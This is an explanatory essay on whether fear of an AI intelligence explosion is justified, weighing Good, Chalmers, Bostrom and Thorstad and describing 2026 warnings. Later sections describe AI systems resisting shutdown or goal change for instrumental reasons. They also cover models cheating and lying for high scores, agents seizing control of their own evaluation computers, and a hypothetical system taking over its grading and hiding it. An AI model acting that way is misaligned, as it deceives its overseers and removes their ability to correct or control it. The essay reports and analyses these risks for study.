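# Is fear of an intelligence explosion well grounded? Religious and secular views of the singularity

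## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it would mean for fear of it to be well grounded

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in AI capability, caused by AI systems designing better successors, which design better ones in turn. The best-known statement of the idea is by the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

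The philosopher David Chalmers later filled in the steps in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). Suppose that people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It will be better at design than they are, so it can design a machine better than any they could have built. Since they built it, it can therefore design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. Chalmers added the condition that each machine must actually do what it is capable of doing. Good (1962) had already noted that this could fail because a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Neither remark addresses the possibility that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, even as the machines become better designers. Working out which effect is larger takes growth equations.

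Good was hopeful in 1965, but with reservations. His paper that year opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote Good usually leave out this sentence and the condition at the end of another. Good wrote that people would have no need to invent anything more after the first ultraintelligent machine, but only if it proved "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He had already raised the danger in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he expected the explosion to end in either utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled it.

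Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but Good's reasoning about successors didn't depend on a date. Good did better at predicting the design. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading systems are very large artificial neural networks.

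### How the explosion became a singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity", which Good did not use, beginning with a magazine column in January 1983. In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole and predicted that the world would pass "far beyond our understanding". He was complaining partly as a novelist, since nobody can write a realistic story about an interstellar future if nobody can extrapolate past that point.

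*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines the singularity as the point at which "our models must be discarded". Because this definition concerns the limits of prediction, Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, called it "Event Horizon" when he divided views of the singularity into three schools. It is also broader than Good's idea, because Vinge allowed several routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up", and so might large networks together with their users. People might merge closely enough with their machines to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

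Taken strictly, the horizon metaphor is a problem for both fear and hope, because someone who cannot see past a point cannot be confident that ruin or paradise lies there. Vinge did not take it that strictly. He reasoned by analogy from how people treat animals, and named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility. The metaphor's meaning has since changed. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon", he meant a point of no return rather than a limit on what anyone can see.

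The inventor Ray Kurzweil changed the meaning of "singularity" again. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the singularity is a period, rather than a moment, in which technology changes so fast that its exponential curve looks vertical to people living through it. Kurzweil insisted that the growth rate stays finite. His later book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, repeats this point and calls the term a metaphor. It describes the event as humans merging with AI and still places it around 2045.

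AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at that date. He put the combined computing power of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He projected that by the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world would be spending about 10¹² dollars a year on computing, enough to buy a billion times that amount, so each year's new hardware would at least match the computing power of all human brains. Kurzweil did not think this change profound enough to count as the singularity. He set the singularity in the mid-2040s, when a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and each year's new hardware would have a billion times humanity's computing power. AI Impacts could find no clear reason for choosing a billion, and the exponential curve does not provide one, because it has no point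 at which it turns vertical. A different threshold would have given a different year. The calculation also covers only hardware, so Kurzweil needed a separate argument, based on progress in brain science, that the software would be ready in time.

"Singularity" has therefore meant a limit on prediction and a date on a curve, and many people also use it for Good's runaway process. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) usefully separates these ideas. Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, a feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI. The intelligence explosion is the process that the loop may drive, and the singularity is the end state, a break in human history. A mathematical singularity is a point in time at which a modelled quantity goes to infinity, which neither Vinge's definition nor Kurzweil's requires.

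### Four claims that travel together

People who say that the singularity is coming and that it is dangerous usually make four claims together: that AI will reach human level, that AI-driven research will then accelerate, that this will produce superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work), and that the result will be disastrous. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the next.

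Someone can expect human-level AI without expecting it to set off accelerating progress. Governments might forbid the research, a war might set it back, or the machines might not be inclined to do it. Chalmers called such possibilities "defeaters" and claimed only that superintelligence would come in their absence. AI might also improve itself without the improvements compounding. Zhang and colleagues borrow a distinction between weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed framework and its gains dwindle, and strong self-improvement, in which it gets better at improving. They found no deployed system that had convincingly reached the strong kind. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes acceleration through better software alone, through software and chip design together, and through the whole chain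 of production, including chip factories. Someone who thinks progress through software alone would stall may still expect acceleration through one of the broader routes.

Accelerating research need not lead to superintelligence either. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed, would arrive at a single human insight after a thousand years of dog life. Machines that did human-quality research a thousand times faster would transform science, but they might still reach a limit that speed alone could not overcome. Chalmers conceded that physics must impose some limit, but saw no reason to think that human brains are near it.

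Kurzweil expects machines to far surpass human intelligence, but he does not expect disaster, mainly because he thinks people will merge with the machines. In 2005 he called the coming epoch "neither utopian nor dystopian" and acknowledged that it would also amplify human destructiveness.

Keeping the claims apart matters because their probabilities multiply. The chance of disaster by this route is the chance of human-level AI, times the chance of acceleration given human-level AI, and so on. Someone who puts each of the four steps at 80 per cent arrives at about 41 per cent for the whole, while someone who puts each at 50 per cent arrives at about 6 per cent. Two people who differ moderately at each step can therefore differ greatly about the overall risk. The product leaves out other dangers from AI, since human researchers might reach superintelligence by steady work without an explosion,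 and weaker systems can do serious harm.

### When a fear is well grounded

A fear is well grounded if the evidence makes the feared event likely enough, the event would be bad enough, and people can influence it. The worse the event would be, the less likely it needs to be. A one per cent chance that a bridge will collapse is a very good reason to close it, even though the same chance of rain is no reason to stay at home. Chalmers relied on this when he wrote that even a small chance of a singularity would make it worth asking what forms it might take and whether anyone could improve the outcome. But some evidence must support the small chance, or fear of every imaginable catastrophe would be well grounded.

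The requirement that people can influence the outcome is the most open to dispute. A dying patient may reasonably fear a death that no doctor can prevent. But people mostly urge fear of an intelligence explosion on others as a reason to regulate, slow down or prepare, and urging it would be pointless if nothing could alter the outcome. Good came close to believing that nothing could. In a biographical note of 1998, which Barrat found among papers kept by Good's former assistant, Good suspected that the word "survival" in his paper's opening sentence should now read "extinction". He thought that international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that human beings were lemmings. If he was right, the danger is likely and terrible, and nothing can be done about it. Vinge agreed that competition makes the singularity unstoppable if it is technically possible,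 but he thought people were still free to set the initial conditions, even if, as with starting an avalanche, they cannot tell which nudge is the right one.

How common a fear is does not determine whether it is well grounded. A year before Good's paper appeared, Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, told readers of *Fortune* that the notion of man-made devices destroying their makers had haunted the human race since its beginnings, and cited Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice. People did not need Good's argument to feel this fear, but the fear's age has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

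A fear's usefulness also doesn't show whether it is well grounded, since a groundless fear may make engineers careful and a justified one may paralyse them. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman comes close to confusing the two questions in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He calls a Fields medallist's forecast of superhuman AI mathematics as irresponsible as forecasts that AI will soon kill everyone, and gives particular weight to the mathematics forecast's demoralizing effect on young mathematicians. That effect may be real, but it is a reason to announce such a forecast carefully, not to think it false. Klainerman also has other arguments that do bear on whether it is true.

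### Hope, alarm and doubt

Some religious people welcome the coming of superhuman intelligence and others dread it, and the same is true of secular people.

| | Hopeful | Alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Religious** | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin | Paul Kingsnorth |
| **Secular** | Ray Kurzweil | I. J. Good, by 1998 |

Teilhard, a French Jesuit priest who died in 1955, never heard Good's argument. He held that technological civilization was becoming a kind of planetary brain, and that this was the next stage in the ascent of mind. Moynihan shows in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* that Teilhard expected, and welcomed, the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess compares him to Kurzweil, because both men saw humankind as the agent that will eventually fill all matter with mind. Kingsnorth, an English novelist and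 Orthodox Christian, has suggested that the builders of AI are giving a body to a hostile spiritual power. His alarm does not depend on Good's reasoning about successors. Good gave up belief in God when young, and went from hope to alarm between 1965 and 1998 without becoming religious.

Moynihan observes that people who want to speed AI up and people who want to make it safe both believe in a threshold, possibly a near one, beyond which everything recognizably human may dissolve. Doubters do not believe in such a threshold, so they are not in the table. One doubter, Klainerman, grants that AI has done extraordinary things in mathematics, including the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in September 2026, reportedly the work of as many as 10,000 AI agents. But he denies that such feats show AI can sustain its own improvement without people. He compares that task to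 making a living cell from ordinary chemicals, where chemists have produced many of the parts but nobody has got them to keep one another going. His doubts rest partly on a conviction that reality extends beyond the physical world and that the mind can explore it. Other doubters are materialists who expect the returns on research to run out.

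## The secular case for expecting an intelligence explosion and fearing it

Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine, and gave his reasoning in a few lines. In 2010 Chalmers rebuilt it with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. In his terms, "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

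1. Before long there will be AI, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concluded that superintelligence will come before too long unless something prevents it. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. His argument alone therefore doesn't justify expecting superintelligence in a year or two, and most people who expect it that early rely on recent evidence about AI research.

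### The three premises

Chalmers had two reasons for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, a system of parts that obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Critics such as the philosopher John Searle object that a simulated brain might understand nothing. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence only by what a system does, because a machine whose outputs merely look superintelligent would change the world just as much. He thought it more important to answer the objection that the brain is not wholly mechanical and is partly controlled by something no engineer could copy. He judged the evidence to be against this but did not consider the matter entirely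 settled.

The second premise depends on people first reaching AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Emulating a brain more accurately does not help either, since even a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning qualifies because people can improve a working algorithm or train it further. Events have supported Chalmers here, since developers built today's leading systems by machine learning and have made successive generations more capable by doing both.

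Most of the difficulty lies in the third premise. Chalmers argues for it by induction, reasoning that if each system can build one significantly more intelligent than itself, the series must eventually reach superintelligence. This requires what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if a 10 per cent gain makes possible only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, there is no explosion, because the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent however long the series continues.

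In support of the thesis, Chalmers pointed out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. The comparison shows that small differences in ability can matter a great deal, but not that they still matter as much once designers have used up the easier ideas.

It is also unclear what "10 per cent more intelligent" means. Chalmers admitted that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore gave a second version that does not refer to intelligence. It requires some ability, such as programming, that people can use to build systems with more of the same ability, which can then do likewise. Other abilities that people care about, such as doing science or waging war, must also increase with it, because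 an explosion in programming skill alone would matter little.

The defeaters include resource shortages, wars, bans and unwilling machines. Chalmers counted as defeaters only things that stop people or machines from using an ability they already have, because the claim that "superintelligence will come unless something prevents it" would otherwise be nearly trivial. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, but doubted that deliberate prevention could work indefinitely. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to stop research toward superintelligence, the consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first.

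Two years later, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper. He gave the argument from evolution a secondary role, partly because of an objection from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, the only beings who can wonder about it are those on the few planets where it did, so the existence of human beings is little evidence of how hard the process is to repeat. Chalmers also admitted that he had no "knockdown argument" that AI++ is possible, though he would find it extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the limit. He thought the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on it.

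Chalmers wrote a parody of Good's argument that tests the thesis well, after a teacher in one of his audiences remarked that what applies to designing machines may also apply to teaching people. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we train to surpass every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" should follow, but nobody expects one. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and a pupil's brain has limited capacity. Defenders of Good's argument can reply that engineers can give a machine more memory and more processors, which no teacher can do for a pupil. They need that reply because Good's argument has the same form as the parody.

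Chalmers had a fallback argument in case the thesis fails. Even if no machine could think much better than the best people, machines could think faster and there could be more of them. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thought it would be very close to AI++.

### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the question of speed, using a simple ratio:

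rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, whether from its developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement requires. Progress accelerates if optimization power grows faster than recalcitrance. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be quite low for a system that developers could improve simply by running it on more computers or letting it read everything on the internet.

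Bostrom gave an example in which outside researchers put in a constant effort and the system's capability doubles every 18 months, which requires recalcitrance to halve with each doubling. If the system then adds effort in proportion to its own capability, total effort is twice the original level once the system contributes as much as all the outsiders together. Effort keeps growing from that point, so the next doubling takes about 7.5 months, and the ones after it take roughly 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. Less than a day before 18 months have passed since that point, capability reaches a thousand times its level at the start of the period, and at 18 months the equation gives infinity, a mathematical singularity. He expected physical limits to intervene before then, if nothing else did so sooner.

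The example depends heavily on the assumption that recalcitrance falls, and sceptics about the explosion concentrate on this assumption. If recalcitrance stays constant, the same feedback produces only exponential growth, and if it rises fast enough, progress slows even though the system does more and more of the work.

### Why speed would be dangerous

Chalmers left open whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad. It might end disease and poverty, or it might wipe out humanity. One argument for fearing an explosion is that a very fast transition would be dangerous even if a slower transition to the same technology were safe.

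*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) briefly lists the dangers of an intelligence explosion. Its main finding is that growth towards a mathematical singularity is harder to achieve than recent models suggest, but the dangers it lists require only that AI speed up its own development considerably.

Ord's first worry is that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the things that create risk more than the things that reduce it. If a laboratory trains models ten times faster, legislatures will not speed up to match, and the company's own deliberations and safety research may lag too. He also worries that a single misaligned system, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, could deliberately corrupt every later system, because it would be helping to build them. Bigger jumps between releases would give society less chance to learn from the harm done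 by systems of intermediate power. The leader would also pull further ahead of its rivals. A lead of a few months matters little when progress is slow, but if those months contain several years' worth of advances, the winner may take everything. Ord mentions several possible restrictions, including limits on how much capability may rise per month, enforced pauses at set levels and bans on some approaches.

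Developers who share these worries often hope that AI will also speed up safety research. That would help with at least the first danger on Ord's list, if people could trust the research. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, calls full automation of this work a contradiction in terms. Building the automated safety researcher would be the last safety work that people did themselves, and they would have to get it right without a clear idea of the situations it would face. People could instead stay involved throughout, but they may not be able to keep up or to evaluate what the AI tells them. Conitzer compares them to a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges defer to a simple program on a familiar question, engineers are unlikely to overrule a superhuman system's approval of its even more capable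 successor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, similarly argues that people cannot always leave the wider challenges of an explosion to future AI systems, even if those systems are aligned.

It is less clear what people should prepare for. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the members had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined today's AI, but much better at hacking and proving theorems. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots by itself but still reasons in terms people can follow. Still others imagined AI whose concepts are so foreign that asking people's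 opinion would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer doubts that anybody knows how to argue for one of these over the others. This is a problem for the whole case, because a safeguard against the mildest outcome may be useless against the most extreme.

### Why a machine might seek power

Speed would matter less if the machines had no reason to act against people. The main argument that they would have such a reason is instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro set out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Bostrom later developed. According to this argument, agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals.

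Two AI systems, one whose only goal is to prove theorems and another whose only goal is to move cargo, would both have a reason to prevent people from switching them off, even if neither cared about survival for its own sake. Once switched off, the first would prove no more theorems and the second would move no more cargo. Both would do better with more money and computers. Both would also have a reason to stop people from changing their goals, since a theorem-prover that came to prefer chess would prove fewer theorems. The systems could have these reasons without malice or a fear of death, but the argument does assume that a very intelligent system can have a goal this narrow, which follows from the orthogonality thesis.

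The argument shows what would be useful to an agent that pursues a goal single-mindedly, but not that developers will build such agents. An agent that wants little, or that wants above all to stay within its permissions, would have much less reason to seize anything. The argument is therefore incomplete without an account of what training puts into AI systems. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, offered one in three public lectures in November 2026 (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano, 2026). He argued that current methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

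Christiano's main example is the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. But the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* describes how a later system might go further. If a task is hard enough, the best way to get a high score is to take over the grading. People would object, so the system has a reason to hide what it has done, perhaps by gaining control of the company's computers, and then a reason to protect that control against everyone else. The commentary also lists ways this could stop. The system might collect its reward and lose interest, it might think the risk too great,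 or people might notice in time. The incident is good evidence for the early steps, because agents have now taken them, but so far only argument supports the later ones.

### Who makes the case now

For decades, the people who worried about an intelligence explosion mostly worked outside the laboratories that might cause one, but that is no longer true. On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a warning through a programme on AI policy at the University of Cambridge. "Once an intelligence explosion begins," they wrote, "the window for action may close." As Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*, they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jack Clark. All of them wrote in a personal capacity.

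Their evidence included figures from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Some tentative extrapolations suggested that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. Once AI reaches expert level, they estimated, a single developer could run a workforce equivalent to millions of top researchers, which is much like Chalmers's fallback. They feared that AI would outrun society's ability to adapt, that checks on power would weaken, and that people would lose control of AI, which they thought could at worst lead to human extinction.

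The Anthropic figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. A company whose AI writes four fifths of the code will not progress five times as fast if its staff still choose the experiments and everyone waits for the same training runs. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that the pioneers described a scenario in which a year of advances takes weeks, but called an explosion far from certain. Limited computing power, diminishing returns, slow training runs or work that is hard to automate could prevent it. They asked for correspondingly moderate measures: mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluators, safety requirements for testing powerful systems, and a way to pause some kinds of AI work if necessary.

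Some people dismiss such warnings from inside the industry as advertising. Conitzer accepts that scepticism about companies' claims is healthy, but wonders whether any company would promote a product by saying how much damage it could do. Hinton's warnings have become starker since he left Google some years ago. He told the BBC in September that a 10 per cent risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate".

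Christiano goes further than the September paper. He helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, led safety work at the American government's AI agency, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In November he opened his lectures by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By this he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world as people do now, and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military.

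His numbers need some care because they rest on different assumptions. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He thought the risk of a takeover in that year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly higher than 10 per cent if developers skip precautions that would slow them down. According to the lectures, building AI in the fastest and easiest way would make a takeover something like a coin flip. These figures are an expert's considered opinion, and Christiano says that no quantitative model lies behind them and that no class of similar past events could supply one.

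He changed his mind about the timing because AI systems had come to perform so well in mathematics and computer science, and because the evaluation organisation METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up. He also worries that stopping may be impossible by the time it is necessary. If a company built a dangerously powerful model and held it back, a rival state might steal it, and waiting would then be too risky for the company. So he wants developers to pause work on better algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets.

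### Whether AI research is like mathematics

Patel came to a similar view during 2026. Early that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030.

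The argument starts from how suddenly AI became good at mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the subject, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI will become good at AI research just as suddenly because it is the same kind of work. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* includes his description of the mathematical progress at which AI excels as "unlocking a ton of low-hanging fruit" through enormous persistence. Mathematics also lets an AI system check its own results, so it can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. His critics mainly dispute whether AI research offers anything comparable.

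Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he replied to some of his readers' comments. One reader, who used AI at work every day, saw nothing like the progress he described. Patel largely agreed about the present. He said that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. But he claims that AI needs to excel at only one job, AI research. He thinks this would produce, in a single year, as much progress as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that the resulting systems would be generally capable.

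Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that progress in AI is largely a matter of turning vague aims into measures that a system cannot cheat, and finding data to match. Patel replied that good measures already exist. Developers can test how accurately a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. They could also train a model only on texts written before 1700 and see how long it takes to work out general relativity. He and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, had also compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in basic training than better designs did. But the data improved mainly through better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do that work without expertise in other fields, so an AI that could do their job could presumably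 do it too.

This is a good answer about data, at least for basic training, but it is less complete about measures. In Chalmers's terms, Patel has found an ability that might amplify itself, but he still has to show that other abilities will improve with it. He points to the transformer, the design behind current language models, which was built for translation but turned out to work for text and images generally. Reasoning models, too, began with school mathematics and simple programming and then proved useful elsewhere. In both cases, narrow research had broad results. But Patel also gives an example of the opposite, the model that can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit his videos.

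People who doubt that an explosion is close can still think the worry is justified. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at over 50 per cent, and Ege Erdil put it at around 20 per cent. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that either figure was high enough to make a serious plan necessary. They disagreed more about how future systems would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice. Instrumental convergence is a reason to be less reassured, because a system too weak to win a conflict does best to behave well whatever its goals are.

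## The secular case that the fear is misplaced

Chalmers's commentators largely passed over his proportionality thesis, that the ability to design intelligent systems keeps pace with intelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad has since examined it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level, but he doubts that the growth in intelligence others expect will follow.

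Thorstad disputes the claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Exponential growth is often too slow for that. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even a quantity that doubles every two years needs 20. Most defenders of the claim have therefore assumed faster growth, such as Bostrom's curve, which reaches infinity in 18 months. A famous 1960 model, which Thorstad cites, fitted this kind of curve to the world's population and had it reaching infinity by 2026, but the population that year is a little over eight billion.

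### The burden of proof

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that extraordinary claims, meaning those that are improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, need extraordinary evidence. He thinks the claim that growth will be sustained at these rates clearly qualifies, so its defenders have to do more than show that nothing rules it out.

People who expect an intelligence explosion can answer that accelerating growth is less unusual than it sounds. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the human population grew faster as it got larger. An explosion in AI would then continue an old pattern. But forecasters who extrapolated this pattern in 1960 were wrong, because population growth began to slow within a decade.

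A better answer is that growth may become dangerous before it produces vastly superhuman machines. Most of the dangers that Ord lists require only a large speed-up. A takeover of the kind Christiano fears requires machines that can outmanoeuvre the people guarding them, which may not take a thousand times human intelligence. The case for fear can therefore rest on a smaller claim, which needs less evidence. In October 2025, Thorstad complained to the podcaster Jacob Haimes, in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that people now defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, with no accelerating growth and no vastly superhuman machines, as if nobody had ever claimed more. He considers this a different claim that needs its own discussion.

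He is right that it is different, but it may still be the one worth worrying about. Thorstad's paper describes the obstacles it would have to overcome. Slower growth gives rivals and governments time to react. Destroying humanity is very hard, and less powerful machines might be unable to do it. Even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably not be enough. And if the danger is distant, later generations may be better placed to deal with it. This last point is much weaker now that researchers such as Christiano think a takeover could come within a year.

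### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. The most relevant example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The chip industry kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014 while the productivity of its research fell eighteen-fold.

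Research productivity declines partly because people need ever longer to master what their predecessors discovered. AI systems doing research would avoid that problem, but Thorstad argues that they could not avoid the main cause, which is that the easier discoveries get made first and leave harder ones for any later researcher.

The best reply to Thorstad starts from his own example of chips, which kept improving on schedule because the industry put in enough extra effort to make up for the harder problems. A better AI system, unlike a new drug, can help develop its successor. If programmers make it twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, which depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Thorstad acknowledges that several models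 with explosive growth already allow for diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have since estimated that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, argues that the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process goes only ten times faster. He thinks the slow parts will include mining, building chip factories and generating power. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the research itself also becomes less efficient, because the more agents and computing power a company uses on a problem, the more of their work is lost or repetitive.

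But a tenfold speed-up would put a decade of progress into a single year, which is fast enough for laws and safety research to fall behind, as Ord worries they will. The slow tenth may also shrink, because engineers will work on whatever is holding them up. And an explosion might not have to wait for new mines and factories. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models AI systems that improve only their own software, with the computing power for experiments held constant. The experiments may still be a bottleneck, though.

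Ord agrees with Thorstad that some delays will remain. An AI system can take seconds to rewrite the program that directs its work, but a better way of training a large model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. Ord doubts that any of these times can fall to zero. He thinks the result could well be exponential growth at machine speed, which would still be far faster than progress by human researchers alone.

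Thorstad's fourth reason is that the laws of physics eventually limit growth. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing them more tightly makes circuits overheat, and new factories cost billions. Many forecasters expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s, and most of the others thought it already had.

No one disputes that an intelligence explosion would have a limit, but that limit would be reassuring only if it were not far above human ability. Ord lists many possible limits. Some could be low, such as a shortage of training data or some weakness in the AI that starts the process. Others are very high, such as the energy of the sun. We can't tell from the size of transistors which to expect. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics evidently allows a great deal of intelligence for very little power.

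### Whether intelligence keeps up with its inputs

Even if computer hardware keeps improving exponentially, computers' intelligence may not. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in step with hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years, which he finds hard to believe. So exponential growth in intelligence would need even faster growth in computing power.

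CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, had published a similar argument based on chess. If designing machines is like playing chess, in that each improvement in the designer yields a smaller gain than the last, Good was wrong to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Ord replies that chess cannot show that intelligence grows slowly, because the same progress can be linear on one measure and exponential on another. A lead of 400 points in Elo, the rating system for chess players, means odds of ten to one in the stronger player's favour. If a program gains 400 points every few years against an opponent who never improves, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of winning rise exponentially, from ten to one to a hundred to one and then a thousand to one.

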